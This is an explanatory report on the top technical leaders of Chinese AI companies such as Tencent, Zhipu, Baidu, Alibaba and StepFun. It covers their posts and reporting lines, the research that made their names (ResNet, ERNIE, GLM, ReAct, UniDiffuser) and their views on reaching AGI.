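# Chief scientists and top technical leaders of Chinese AI developers

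## Who holds the top technical posts, and how much power do the posts carry?

Roughly a dozen Chinese companies develop their own large AI models. Some are established technology groups: Baidu, which runs a search engine and develops the Ernie models; Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops Qwen; ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot; and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones. Others began as start-ups. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. MiniMax was founded in 2021, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun in 2023. ShengShu, a smaller firm, specialises in generating video. The best-known people directing research at these companies include Tang Jie at Zhipu, Zhu Jun at ShengShu, Yao Shunyu at Tencent, Zhang Xiangyu at StepFun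 and Wang Haifeng at Baidu.

Their companies build foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Training begins with pre-training on a very large body of data, followed by post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behaviour. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Several of the companies publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download and run these open weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

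The terms for longer-term research are less precise. The leaders define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in different ways. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and "superalignment" is the same work for superintelligence. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by how its internal parts work.

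A chief technology officer (CTO) is responsible for a company's technology, which may or may not include its AI models. A chief scientist holds a senior research post, with authority that can range from giving advice to running all model development. Sometimes the title covers only one field or division. Baidu has a chief scientist just for computer vision. When The Wire China profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in February 2025, Tian Qi's post at Huawei was in the consumer-devices unit.

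### The posts in December 2026

Where the table gives an "in post" date, that is the latest firm confirmation of the appointment.

| Person | Company and post | Since | Reports to, or works beside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Zhipu, founder and chief scientist | 2019, when the company began | Beside chief executive Zhang Peng |
| Zhu Jun | ShengShu, founder and chief scientist | 2023, when the company began | Beside a separate chief executive |
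| Yao Shunyu | Tencent, chief AI scientist and head of three departments | 17 December 2025; further departments in July and September 2026 | President Martin Lau; Lu Shan for the departments |
| Zhang Xiangyu | StepFun, chief scientist | Company began in 2023 | Beside chief executive Jiang Daxin and CTO Zhu Yibo |
| Wang Haifeng | Baidu, CTO | May 2019; in post August 2026 | Chief executive Robin Li |
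| Zhou Jingren | Alibaba Cloud, CTO | In post March 2026 | Under chief executive Eddie Wu |
| Wu Yonghui | ByteDance, head of basic research at Seed, its model-research division | Early 2025 | Chief executive Liang Rubo |
| Zhu Yibo | StepFun, CTO | Company began in 2023 | Beside Jiang Daxin and Zhang Xiangyu |
| Tian Qi | Huawei, chief scientist of the devices unit | In post February 2025 | Within the devices unit |

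Nearly all of these companies follow one of four arrangements for technical leadership. Tang and Zhu Jun are professors who founded their companies. Yao and Wu Yonghui are researchers whom a large company hired to run model development. Wang and Zhou Jingren are long-serving CTOs. At DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the founder is chief executive and leads the research himself, so none of the three appears in the table.

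### Tencent: a hired researcher with a growing remit

Yao, who also goes by Vinces Yao, was 28 and had come from OpenAI when Tencent announced his appointment on 17 December 2025. He has two reporting lines, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). As chief AI scientist, in the CEO's office, he reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. As head of the large language model and AI infrastructure departments, the latter of which handles the computing systems on which models train and run, he reports to Lu Shan, president of the Technology Engineering Group. The chief scientist post gives him access to the top of the company, and running the departments also gives him engineers and machines, which a purely advisory chief scientist would lack.

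Pandaily's *Tencent Steps Up Core AI Push* (2025) reported that the same restructuring created departments for AI data and for a data computing platform. Yao did not head either at first. In July 2026 Tencent merged the language-model department with the department for multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and put him in charge of the combined Foundation Model Department. In September he also took over AI Data. These dates come from DoNews' *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026), an admiring opinion column that relies on a business-information service's digest of media reports. The columnist, Zhang Qian, concludes that one person now controls the whole core of Hunyuan, from model research through computing to data and evaluation.

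That seems about right for the models, but not for products. Tencent had moved its chatbot, Yuanbao, into the cloud division early in 2025, and none of the departments on Yao's list is a product department. He works around this through what he calls "co-design", in which model and product teams develop together from the start so that the model team sees real uses and complaints early. This presumably requires the goodwill of managers who do not work for him.

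Yao's first task was to find out what was wrong with Hunyuan. According to DoNews, he discovered that the previous team had mixed test questions into the training data. A model trained this way does well on leaderboards but can still disappoint users. He then asked Lau that top management not look at leaderboards for at least a year after the new model's release, and Lau agreed. Yao's team also dropped the mid-year performance review and set a schedule of results every two or three months and a major version every six months.

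Tencent had released the previous generation, HY 2.0, on 5 December 2025, before he took the post, so Hy3 is the first that can fairly count as his. It moved from a preview to a full release during 2026, and within a week its usage was more than 68 times its predecessor's. That increase may reflect how little the old model was used as much as how good the new one is. In August Tencent released a preview of Hy4 and published the weights. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, but only 49 billion, about 6 per cent, are active at any one step, so it costs much less to run than its full size would suggest. It can take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

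All of this is expensive, and although Yao can ask for the money as chief scientist, the president and the founder decide whether to spend it. In the second quarter of 2026 Tencent's capital spending reached 52.8 billion yuan, up 176 per cent on a year earlier, and the company paid chip and server suppliers another 51.4 billion yuan in advance. Lau told investors that Tencent could resell computing capacity it had paid for months earlier at a profit of more than 30 per cent, but he preferred to keep it for Tencent's own models and applications. Yao's position is strong because the president and the founder have kept deciding in his favour.

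Tencent has also presented Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist, to officials. On 8 October 2026, Huang Kunming, the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province, visited Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, and Yao sat beside Pony Ma, the company's founder and chief executive. *马化腾与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈，腾讯首席 AI 科学家姚顺雨露面* (杨, 2026) relayed the China News Service report of the meeting. Zhang Qian attaches great significance to Yao's seat, which by custom would go to a long-serving executive. The seating is thin evidence of authority compared with the transfers of July and September, but it suggests that Tencent wants officials to associate Yao with its AI. In May, Ma had been cautious about the company's progress. He told shareholders that a year earlier Tencent thought it had boarded the ship, then found the ship leaking, and that it was now standing on deck but could not yet sit down.

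### Founders, and a chief scientist beside a chief executive

Tang's authority at Zhipu comes from a different source. He co-founded the company and led its AI development, according to The Wire China, and he is still a professor at Tsinghua. Zhang Peng runs the business as chief executive. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Eight shareholders acting in concert, whom WireScreen calls the founder group, hold 30.2 per cent of the company, according to the listing prospectus, which WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) draws on. Hong Kong's listing rules treat 30 per cent of the votes as control. Government bodies hold 4.9 per cent and Tsinghua University 3.5 per cent.

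The 30.2 per cent is the group's stake, not Tang's own. At Tencent, Lau could take a department away from Yao with an internal notice, but outside shareholders would struggle to remove Tang, a founder whose allies control the company. The shareholding does not show how much of the daily model work Tang directs.

At StepFun, at least two people besides Zhang Xiangyu have a strong claim to a say in technical direction, including Jiang Daxin, the founder and chief executive. Jiang spent more than 16 years at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and was chief scientist of one of its centres. Zhu Yibo is CTO, and Yin Qi, best known for running the computer-vision firm Megvii, became chairman in January 2026. Yao, by comparison, runs both the models and the infrastructure under them, work that a company like StepFun can divide between a chief scientist and a CTO.

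Where the founder is also chief executive and lead researcher, the top scientist usually has substantial control of the company. Liang Wenfeng has an 81.6 per cent economic interest in DeepSeek's Chinese operating company, and the commercial investors who joined in June 2026 reportedly accepted non-voting units and a five-year lock-up. Yang Zhilin holds 51.8 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company. At MiniMax, shares with extra votes gave Yan Junjie 72.1 per cent of the voting power when the company listed in January 2026, though his vehicles held only 22.7 per cent of the shares after a sale of new stock that July. These figures, all from WireScreen, measure different things (economic interest, registered holding and votes), so they can't be used to rank the three men. Tencent has invested in all three companies, as well as in Zhipu and StepFun.

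### Baidu and Alibaba: two CTOs

Wang Haifeng has kept his title but lost much of the power that came with it. Baidu's *Haifeng Wang* page dates his appointment as CTO to May 2019. The journalist 王 (2026) reported in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场* that in August 2026 he was still CTO, chaired Baidu's Technical Strategy Committee and headed Baidu Research. By the end of 2018 he was already running Baidu's basic-technology and AI-platform organisations, and he led the development of Ernie Bot, the chatbot that Baidu launched in 2023 ahead of its domestic rivals.

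On 25 November 2025 Baidu announced two new departments for large models. Wu Tian's department would build general-purpose foundation models, and Jia Lei's would tune specialised models for business uses. Both report directly to Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025), which draws on the company's announcement. In May 2026 Baidu placed a model committee above the two departments, and it also reports to Li. The reorganisation took model development out of Wang's line of command, though chairing his committee may leave him some influence over strategy.

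Li's motives are harder to establish. 王, who spoke to an unnamed industry source close to Baidu, attributes the change to heavy research spending that brought in too little revenue. Model performance may have mattered too, although it did not look bad at the time. Baidu had launched ERNIE 5.0 less than two weeks before the reorganisation, and a preview of it tied for second place worldwide on the text ranking of LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers. By August 2026, however, Li was telling investors that he was confident of getting Ernie back into the first tier of foundation models. 刘 (2026), in *不怪Robin不努力*, reads this as an admission that Baidu no longer led.

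The new structure is still changing. Wu Tian gave up the foundation-model department in May to become deputy head of Baidu Research, and on 29 October Baidu confirmed that she had left the company. Sun Tianxiang, who is 29, took over the department in July and joined the model committee. As a doctoral student at Fudan University, he had led work on MOSS, an early Chinese chatbot with open weights. Baidu insiders told 雷峰网 that poor data had held Ernie back, a problem Sun now inherits. The outlet's article, *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人*, suggests that the search and publishing content Baidu once counted as an asset may have become a burden.

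At Alibaba, by contrast, the CTO still appeared to oversee the models in March 2026. Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen, reported to Zhou Jingren, CTO of Alibaba Cloud, but he was losing senior Qwen staff. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned on 3 March, according to TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026), and confirmed it on X early the next morning in a post quoted in Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left at about the same time. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding work, had left for Meta in January.

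Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher who reports directly to Zhou Jingren, took over Yu's duties, according to Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three*. One anonymous insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* blamed Lin's exit on internal rivalry. Some large Chinese internet companies set several teams to work on the same uncertain project at once, a practice known as the "racehorse" system. According to this account, Zhou Hao's direct line to the CTO added one more rival leader of equal rank.

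Liu Dayiheng, who is in his early thirties, now appears to lead Qwen. DoNews mentioned him in passing as Qwen's head in the October 2026 column about Yao. 雷峰网 reported that Baidu held talks with Lin in the first half of the year, before it chose Sun.

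## Where did these leaders come from, and what research made their names?

Four of the five main leaders are known for a particular line of research: Zhang Xiangyu for ResNet (2015), Tang Jie for GLM (2021), Yao Shunyu for ReAct (2022) and Zhu Jun for UniDiffuser (2023). The fifth, Wang Haifeng, is known for Baidu's ERNIE (2019), the work of an organisation he built.

### Zhang Xiangyu and very deep networks

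Zhang received his doctorate from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 2017. According to the university's alumni site, he studied in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, where Sun Jian and He Kaiming supervised him. Zhang, Sun, He Kaiming and Ren Shaoqing wrote the paper that introduced ResNet.

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed that adding layers beyond a certain depth made ordinary networks less accurate, even though more layers ought to help or at least do no harm. They trained two such networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The 18-layer network's first guess was wrong on 27.94 per cent of the validation images, and the 34-layer network's on 28.54 per cent.

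This is odd, because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its 16 extra layers pass their input along unchanged. It did worse even on the images it had trained on, so the problem was that training failed to find such a solution, not that the network had memorised those images and failed on new ones.

The remedy was to add each block's input back to its output:

output = F(x) + x

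Here x is what enters a block of two or three layers, and F(x) is what those layers compute. If the block should leave x unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, which is much easier than making several layers reproduce x exactly. Otherwise, the block learns a correction to x rather than a whole new version of it. Adding x needs no extra parameters and almost no extra computing. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent, compared with 27.88 per cent for an 18-layer network with the same connections. The team went on to build a 152-layer network and won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest by combining several networks. Their combined top five guesses missed the right label on only 3.57 per cent of the test images.

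He and colleagues conjectured that plain deep networks train badly because they learn extremely slowly, but they did not settle the question. They thought it unlikely that the training signal faded as it passed back through the layers, since their measurements showed it staying healthy. Their fix, residual connections, spread well beyond photographs and is also part of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

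Zhang is the paper's second author. The alumni site credits him with the underlying framework and the coding, which is plausible for a second author, though a university has reason to overstate its graduates' work. He then joined the computer-vision firm Megvii, as his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Xiangyu Zhang 0005*) confirms. There he led a group of more than 30 people on basic models. The group's ShuffleNet, a network light enough to run on a phone, helped Megvii win orders from the phone makers OPPO and Xiaomi. He is now reunited at StepFun with Yin Qi, his former boss at Megvii.

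### Wang Haifeng and ERNIE

Wang is from an earlier generation. He took all three of his degrees at Harbin Institute of Technology between 1989 and 1999, according to the institute's page on him. He spent 15 months at Microsoft Research China, as the Beijing laboratory was then called, and a year and a half at iSilk.com. He worked at Toshiba's research centre in China from 2002 to January 2010 and became chief research scientist there.

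Much of his published work there was on machine translation, particularly for languages with little data. Statistical translation systems of the time learned from parallel text, meaning texts that existed in both languages, and many language pairs had little of it. In 2007 Wang and his colleague Wu Hua published a "pivot" method, which connects two languages through a third that has plenty of parallel text with each.

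Wang Haifeng joined Baidu in January 2010 and set up its language-processing department, as Liao (2019) reported in *Baidu Names AI Chief Wang Haifeng as New CTO*. He was also the first Chinese president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly body. Baidu put him in charge of its core search products from 2014 to 2017, so he came to large models with experience running a very big product as well as a research group.

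ERNIE began as an improvement on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT learns by predicting words hidden at random. *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a weakness in this method with a sentence about J. K. Rowling writing the Harry Potter novels. If only "Potter" is missing, the model can guess it from "Harry" without learning who wrote the books. Baidu's team hid whole names and phrases instead, so that the model had to use the rest of the sentence.

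ERNIE beat BERT on all five Chinese-language tasks in the paper, though usually by a point or so. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 78.4 per cent to BERT's 77.2. In a smaller experiment with a tenth of the training data, hiding phrases and names raised accuracy on this test from 76.8 to 77.6 per cent. Using all the data raised it by another 0.8 points, so the extra data helped about as much as the new technique. Nearly nine-tenths of the training sentences came from Baidu's own encyclopedia, news service and discussion forum.

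Wang is not one of the ten authors named on the first ERNIE paper. Wu Hua, his collaborator since the Toshiba years, is named last. Wang is the last-named author on its two successors, a position that usually goes to the senior figure. *ERNIE 2.0* (2019) describes a way to add new training tasks one after another, and *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) adds a knowledge graph, a database of how people, places and things are related, to the plain text. Wang seems to have contributed mostly by building and directing the organisation.

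The same is probably true of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's open-source software for building and training neural networks. Sun and colleagues released ERNIE's code through it. Wang ran the AI-platform organisation and directs the national engineering centre for deep learning, but these posts don't show that he invented the software. Baidu's official biography of him mentions neither PaddlePaddle nor ERNIE.

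### Tang Jie and the blanks in GLM

Tang has spent about 20 years at Tsinghua. He earned two degrees at Yanshan University and then a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2006, according to labindex's *Jie Tang (唐杰)*. That same year he created AMiner, a search engine for academic papers and their authors. Such a system has to identify who wrote each paper, with whom and on what subject. His laboratory became strong in knowledge graphs and in graph neural networks, which learn from data in the form of connected points.

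In 2019 Tang stopped work in both fields. He told a summit in Beijing in January 2026 that the laboratory had been doing well internationally in these fields when it "firmly paused" them and moved everyone to large models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates the speech. Accounts of decisions that turned out well tend to make the choice sound cleaner than it was. Even so, the change came before OpenAI published GPT-3, the model that persuaded many researchers that size mattered, in 2020. Tang and his colleague Li Juanzi founded Zhipu in June 2019 to commercialise the laboratory's research.

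GLM, the method that gave Zhipu's models their name, combines two ways of training. GPT models predict each word from the words before it, which suits writing, but they can't use what comes later in a sentence. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, which suits comprehension, but it predicts each missing word separately and so handles longer gaps badly. In *GLM*, Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) set out a way to get both benefits. Tang was one of the paper's two corresponding authors, along with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot.

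The trainers might take the sentence "The river floods every spring and ruins the lower fields," cut out "every spring" and "the lower fields," and put the same marker in each gap, so the markers don't show how many words are missing. The model then fills the gaps in a random order. Within each gap it writes from left to right, so it produces "every" first and then uses that word to predict "spring." Throughout, it can use all the remaining text on both sides of the gap and any gap it has already filled.

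The length of the gaps decides what the model learns. Short ones that cover about 15 per cent of the text teach comprehension, and a single gap that covers half the document or more teaches writing. Many tests can also become gap-filling. To judge whether a film review is favourable, Du and colleagues would add "It's really" and a blank at the end, then compare two candidate words:

probability of "favourable" = p(good) / (p(good) + p(bad))

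With the same training data and about the same number of parameters, GLM scored 4.6 to 5 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-comprehension tasks. It scored lower on only one task, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

The models soon became much bigger. In 2021 Tang co-led WuDao at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. The second version of WuDao had 1.75 trillion parameters. GLM-130B followed in 2022 with 130 billion, a size its designers chose so that it would fit on a single server with eight of Nvidia's cheaper A100 chips. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes training the model on 96 such servers between 6 May and 3 July, using 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. The Chinese half drew on a large WuDao text collection.

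More than 30 preliminary training runs had failed. The error would suddenly shoot up and the run would collapse. The team noticed that a burst of unusually large adjustments usually came a few steps before a collapse, starting in the layer that turns words into numbers. Cutting that layer's adjustments to a tenth of their size prevented most of the collapses.

GLM-130B outperformed GPT-3, which was then two years old, on many English tests, though by only 0.9 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. It beat Baidu's ERNIE Titan, then the largest Chinese language model, by about 24 per cent on seven Chinese tasks. The team published the weights, code and training logs, and compressed the model to run on four gaming graphics cards. Tang led the project with Dong Yuxiao. Zeng and Liu, the lead authors, did part of the work as interns at Zhipu.

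### Yao Shunyu and ReAct

Two AI researchers have names that are written Yao Shunyu in the Latin alphabet. Tencent's chief AI scientist, 姚顺雨, worked on ReAct and worked at OpenAI. 姚顺宇 trained as a physicist and worked at Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude.

Yao Shunyu studied from 2015 to 2019 in Tsinghua's Yao Class, an elite computer-science programme founded by the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and then took a doctorate at Princeton under Karthik Narasimhan, according to labindex's *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)*. He took an early interest in agents, publishing work in 2020 on language models that play text-based adventure games and helping to build WebShop, a simulated shopping site for testing agents, in 2022. In an interview excerpted in Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026), he said that few others shared his wish to work on agents.

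ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", came out of an internship at Google. Language models could already reason in writing, a technique called chain-of-thought, but they could not check their facts. Other systems could press buttons or run searches, but they did not reason about what to do next. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treated a written thought as another kind of action. The thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the text the model reads before its next step.

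One of their worked examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The action is a Wikipedia search, and the observation is the opening of the article. The second thought is that this opening does not mention an eastern sector, so the next action is to search the page for "eastern sector", which shows that it extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" brings up two regions. The next thought is to use the American one, and a search for it gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The researchers put six examples like this, written by people, in front of each new question, and the model imitated the pattern without further training.

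ReAct did best on tasks that needed many steps. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 per cent of games, compared with 45 per cent for the best prompt with actions alone. An earlier system trained on 100,000 demonstrations for each type of task succeeded in 37 per cent. On WebShop, ReAct had a success rate of 40 per cent, about 10 percentage points above the previous best, while expert humans reached nearly 60 per cent.

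On questions like the one about Colorado, ReAct answered 27.4 per cent correctly, slightly fewer than chain-of-thought's 29.4 per cent. The team read a sample of wrong answers and found that invented facts accounted for 56 per cent of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct reasoned badly more often, and sometimes repeated the same step over and over.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains. In its experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, mixing thoughts with actions made little difference. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even swapping in synonyms could hurt it. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for agents that learn to alternate thoughts and actions in training. Yao and colleagues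 had already found signs that training was the better route. In their tests of smaller models, ReAct was the worst of four methods with prompting alone, but the best after they trained the models on 3,000 successful examples.

Yao joined OpenAI in the summer of 2024 (Tech Buzz China gives both June and August) and left in September 2025. He was a core contributor to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and to Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. Both take an action, read the result and then decide what to do next.

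### Zhu Jun and UniDiffuser

Zhu studied computer science at Tsinghua and worked on probabilistic machine learning with Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China. In this approach, a model learns how likely different outcomes are rather than a single answer. Zhu was then a postdoctoral researcher and project scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as he recounts in GESDA's *Jun Zhu* (2025), and returned to Tsinghua in 2011. He held an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon from 2015 to 2018. Tsinghua University (2026) lists ZhuSuan, an open-source platform, among the projects he has led.

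In 2022, when most of the industry was focused on language models, Zhu judged that the next breakthrough would be in models that generate several kinds of data. He founded ShengShu in March 2023 with students from his laboratory, according to Cao Xiuying (2026), in *世界模型*, a feature for Science and Technology Daily. The UniDiffuser paper, which appeared that month, lists ShengShu among the affiliations and Zhu as corresponding author.

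A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise. During training, the developers add random noise to a picture, anywhere from a trace to so much that nothing of the picture remains, and the network tries to predict the noise they added. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Most such models did one job, usually turning a text prompt into an image. Bao, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale*, trained one network on pairs of images and texts, added noise to both, and gave each its own noise level. The two levels then decide which job the model does:

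| Noise in the image | Noise in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at maximum, then falls | None | An image that matches a given text |
| None | Starts at maximum, then falls | A caption for a given image |
| Starts at maximum, then falls | Stays at maximum | An image with no prompt |
| Starts at maximum, then falls | Falls in step with the image's | A new image and a text to go with it |

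The model can rely on text that has no noise, and it ignores text that is all noise because that text contains no information. The noise levels vary independently in training, so the network learns all four tasks at once, yet each training step still needs only one pass through it. Bao and colleagues found the images comparable to those of specialised systems such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2.

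UniDiffuser needed a network that could take in images and text together. The group had already described a suitable one, U-ViT, in *All are Worth Words* (2022). U-ViT is a transformer that cuts a noisy image into patches and treats the patches, the text and the noise level as items in one sequence. Long connections carry information from its early layers directly to late ones, similar to the shortcuts in ResNet.

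ShengShu's product Vidu applies diffusion to video. The first two references in *Vidu* (2024) are the U-ViT and UniDiffuser papers. Its acknowledgements include ShengShu's data and product teams, Tsinghua's computing centre and China's national science foundation, so the company and the university laboratory were hard to separate at that point. In December 2025 the company and the laboratory released Motus, a model for robots. It extends the UniDiffuser framework to language, video and physical actions, as Liu (2026) reported in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录*.

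### Tsinghua, Microsoft and America

Three of the five, Tang, Zhu and Yao, studied at Tsinghua. The other two, Zhang and Wang, worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Zhu and Yao also spent years at institutions in the United States. If Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as an American employer, all but Tang have worked for one.

They also had different roles in the research. Yao was the lead author of ReAct, and Zhang was a hands-on second author of ResNet. Tang and Zhu were professors directing teams of students, and Wang was an executive several levels above the engineers. Tang, Zhu and Wang therefore owe their reputations less to personal invention than to choosing a direction and finding good people, which may be closer to what their present jobs require.

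At the January summit, Yao argued that China has many strong researchers who will improve on a proven idea but too few who will bet on an unproven one. The careers of these five partly support his view. ERNIE built on BERT, and the stated aim of GLM-130B was to be at least as good as GPT-3. ResNet and ReAct, which opened new directions, came out of work at Microsoft and Google. But Tang left two successful research fields in 2019 for an unproven one, and Zhu bet on generating images and video when most of the money was going into text.

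## What do they mean by AGI, and how do they expect to reach it?

Tang Jie and Zhu Jun have each defined general intelligence and listed the stages leading to it. Yao Shunyu and Zhang Xiangyu have talked more about the next obstacle than about general intelligence itself. The main disagreement is over whether language and code are enough to reach it, or whether a model must also learn from the physical world.

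### Tang Jie and the sum of human intelligence

On 11 July 2026 Tang sent Zhipu's staff a letter titled "The Great Wave Has Come". He wrote that Zhipu would spend the next two years on AGI research and not on quick commercial returns, under a plan called "Touch High". 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) gives the full text. Tang addressed the letter to outside supporters as well as staff, so he presumably wanted investors to read it too. Zhipu's market value had grown tenfold since the January listing and had passed a trillion Hong Kong dollars in June, nearly three times Baidu's. The first restricted shares became free to trade on 8 July, and the price held.

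Tang defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, not the intelligence of one genius. Such a system should be able to produce knowledge as original as the theory of relativity, which he calls the only standard for having reached the summit. This is a much higher bar than many definitions set, since they require only that a system match a capable person at most kinds of work.

Tang describes three steps towards it. The first is handling tasks that last weeks, months or years. His example is a model that learns to think like a top security expert and searches software for flaws without getting tired. The second is groups of agents that run themselves around the clock and could eventually operate a company with no staff. The last and hardest is models that train themselves by writing the code, preparing the data and running the training. He thinks this has already begun, and suspects that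 foreign companies planning clusters of one or two million chips want them mainly for this purpose.

The second step used to look harder because memory, continual learning (picking up new things after training has ended) and self-assessment all seemed to need a breakthrough. Tang now argues that workarounds are gradually solving these problems. A model that can read very long inputs and look things up has something like memory, and releasing new models often enough provides something like continual learning. The claim about continual learning is doubtful, because a model that depends on new releases has to wait for the next one, while a new employee can use what she learned the day before.

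Tang was less relaxed about these problems in January, at AGI-Next, the summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted in Beijing. He listed memory and continual learning among the things models still did badly. In the panel discussion, which Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) translates, he said either might bring the new paradigm he expected that year. He also called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence. He proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources.

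Beyond the three steps, Tang expects self-awareness, emotion, consciousness and finally superintelligence. To support the last of these he borrows an argument from a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. Suppose that no single model ever gets past human level, but that the number of copies the world can run grows tenfold each year. The report's figure of 100 million copies after five years implies a starting point of 1,000:

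1,000 × 10⁵ = 100,000,000

The copies share one underlying model, think a hundred times more efficiently and pass on experience effortlessly, so together they would amount to a superintelligence.

But "AGI" in this argument means one system at human level, whereas Tang has just defined it as the intelligence of everyone combined. By his definition, 100 million cooperating copies might only just qualify as AGI. AGI in his sense is already very close to superintelligence.

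### Is China catching up?

At AGI-Next, Tang warned that the popularity of China's open-weight models could mislead people, because American companies keep most of their models closed. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said the gap "might still be widening"; in Geopolitechs' milder version, it "may not have narrowed".

Tang sounded much more confident in June. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on the 10th, and in response to a post on X about when China might produce a rival, Elon Musk guessed "Probably Q1" of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026) quotes both replies, though Tang is Zhipu's chief scientist, not its chief executive. Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, takes Tang's reply as a forecast for the end of the year. Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2, which ranked second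 only to Fable 5 in Code Arena for front-end coding, the part of a website or program that users see. But Tang did not say which company would match Fable 5, or on what test.

On one widely used measure, the forecast came true in October, though with a model from Moonshot rather than Zhipu. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 55 on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to the model Musk and Tang were discussing, scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, at 58. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, when Fable 5 was almost six months old.

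Harder tests show a bigger gap. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 19.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 16.4 per cent. No model from any other company, Chinese or American, scored above 10.9 per cent. This result does not refute Tang, because Fable 5.2 is a later model than the one he was asked about. It shows how his two remarks can both be right, since a Chinese company can match June's best American model by October and still be behind because American companies have released better ones.

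### Yao Shunyu and the search for good problems

Yao made his main argument in a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, before he joined Tencent. For decades, AI researchers made progress by inventing new methods, and each hard problem tended to need its own. At a Tencent conference on 5 June 2026, he gave the examples of Go, which needed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, and translation, which needed a translation model, according to 黄昱 (2026), in *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会*.

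The change was in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It used to produce models that were each good at a narrow range of tasks. Yao argues that one recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. He compared it at the conference to a hammer that can hit any nail, and he attributes its wider reach to its ability to build on language and reasoning.

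Yao therefore thinks that deciding what a model should do and how to tell whether it has done it now matters more than inventing another way to train it. He points out in the essay that AI had beaten champions and passed difficult exams without changing the economy much, and he blames tests that differ from real work. In a benchmark, a model usually gets a complete task and is graded on its answer, whereas an employee asks questions along the way and gets better at the job over months.

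He applied the same reasoning at AGI-Next to models that teach themselves. He said this had already begun, with Claude writing 95 per cent of the code for its own project, and would come gradually. The bottleneck, he said, was imagination, because nobody had specified what a self-taught system should achieve. It might, for example, reliably make money by trading or solve an old scientific problem. Tang's standard, a discovery like relativity, does name an achievement, but it can't be used to check whether this month's model is better than last month's.

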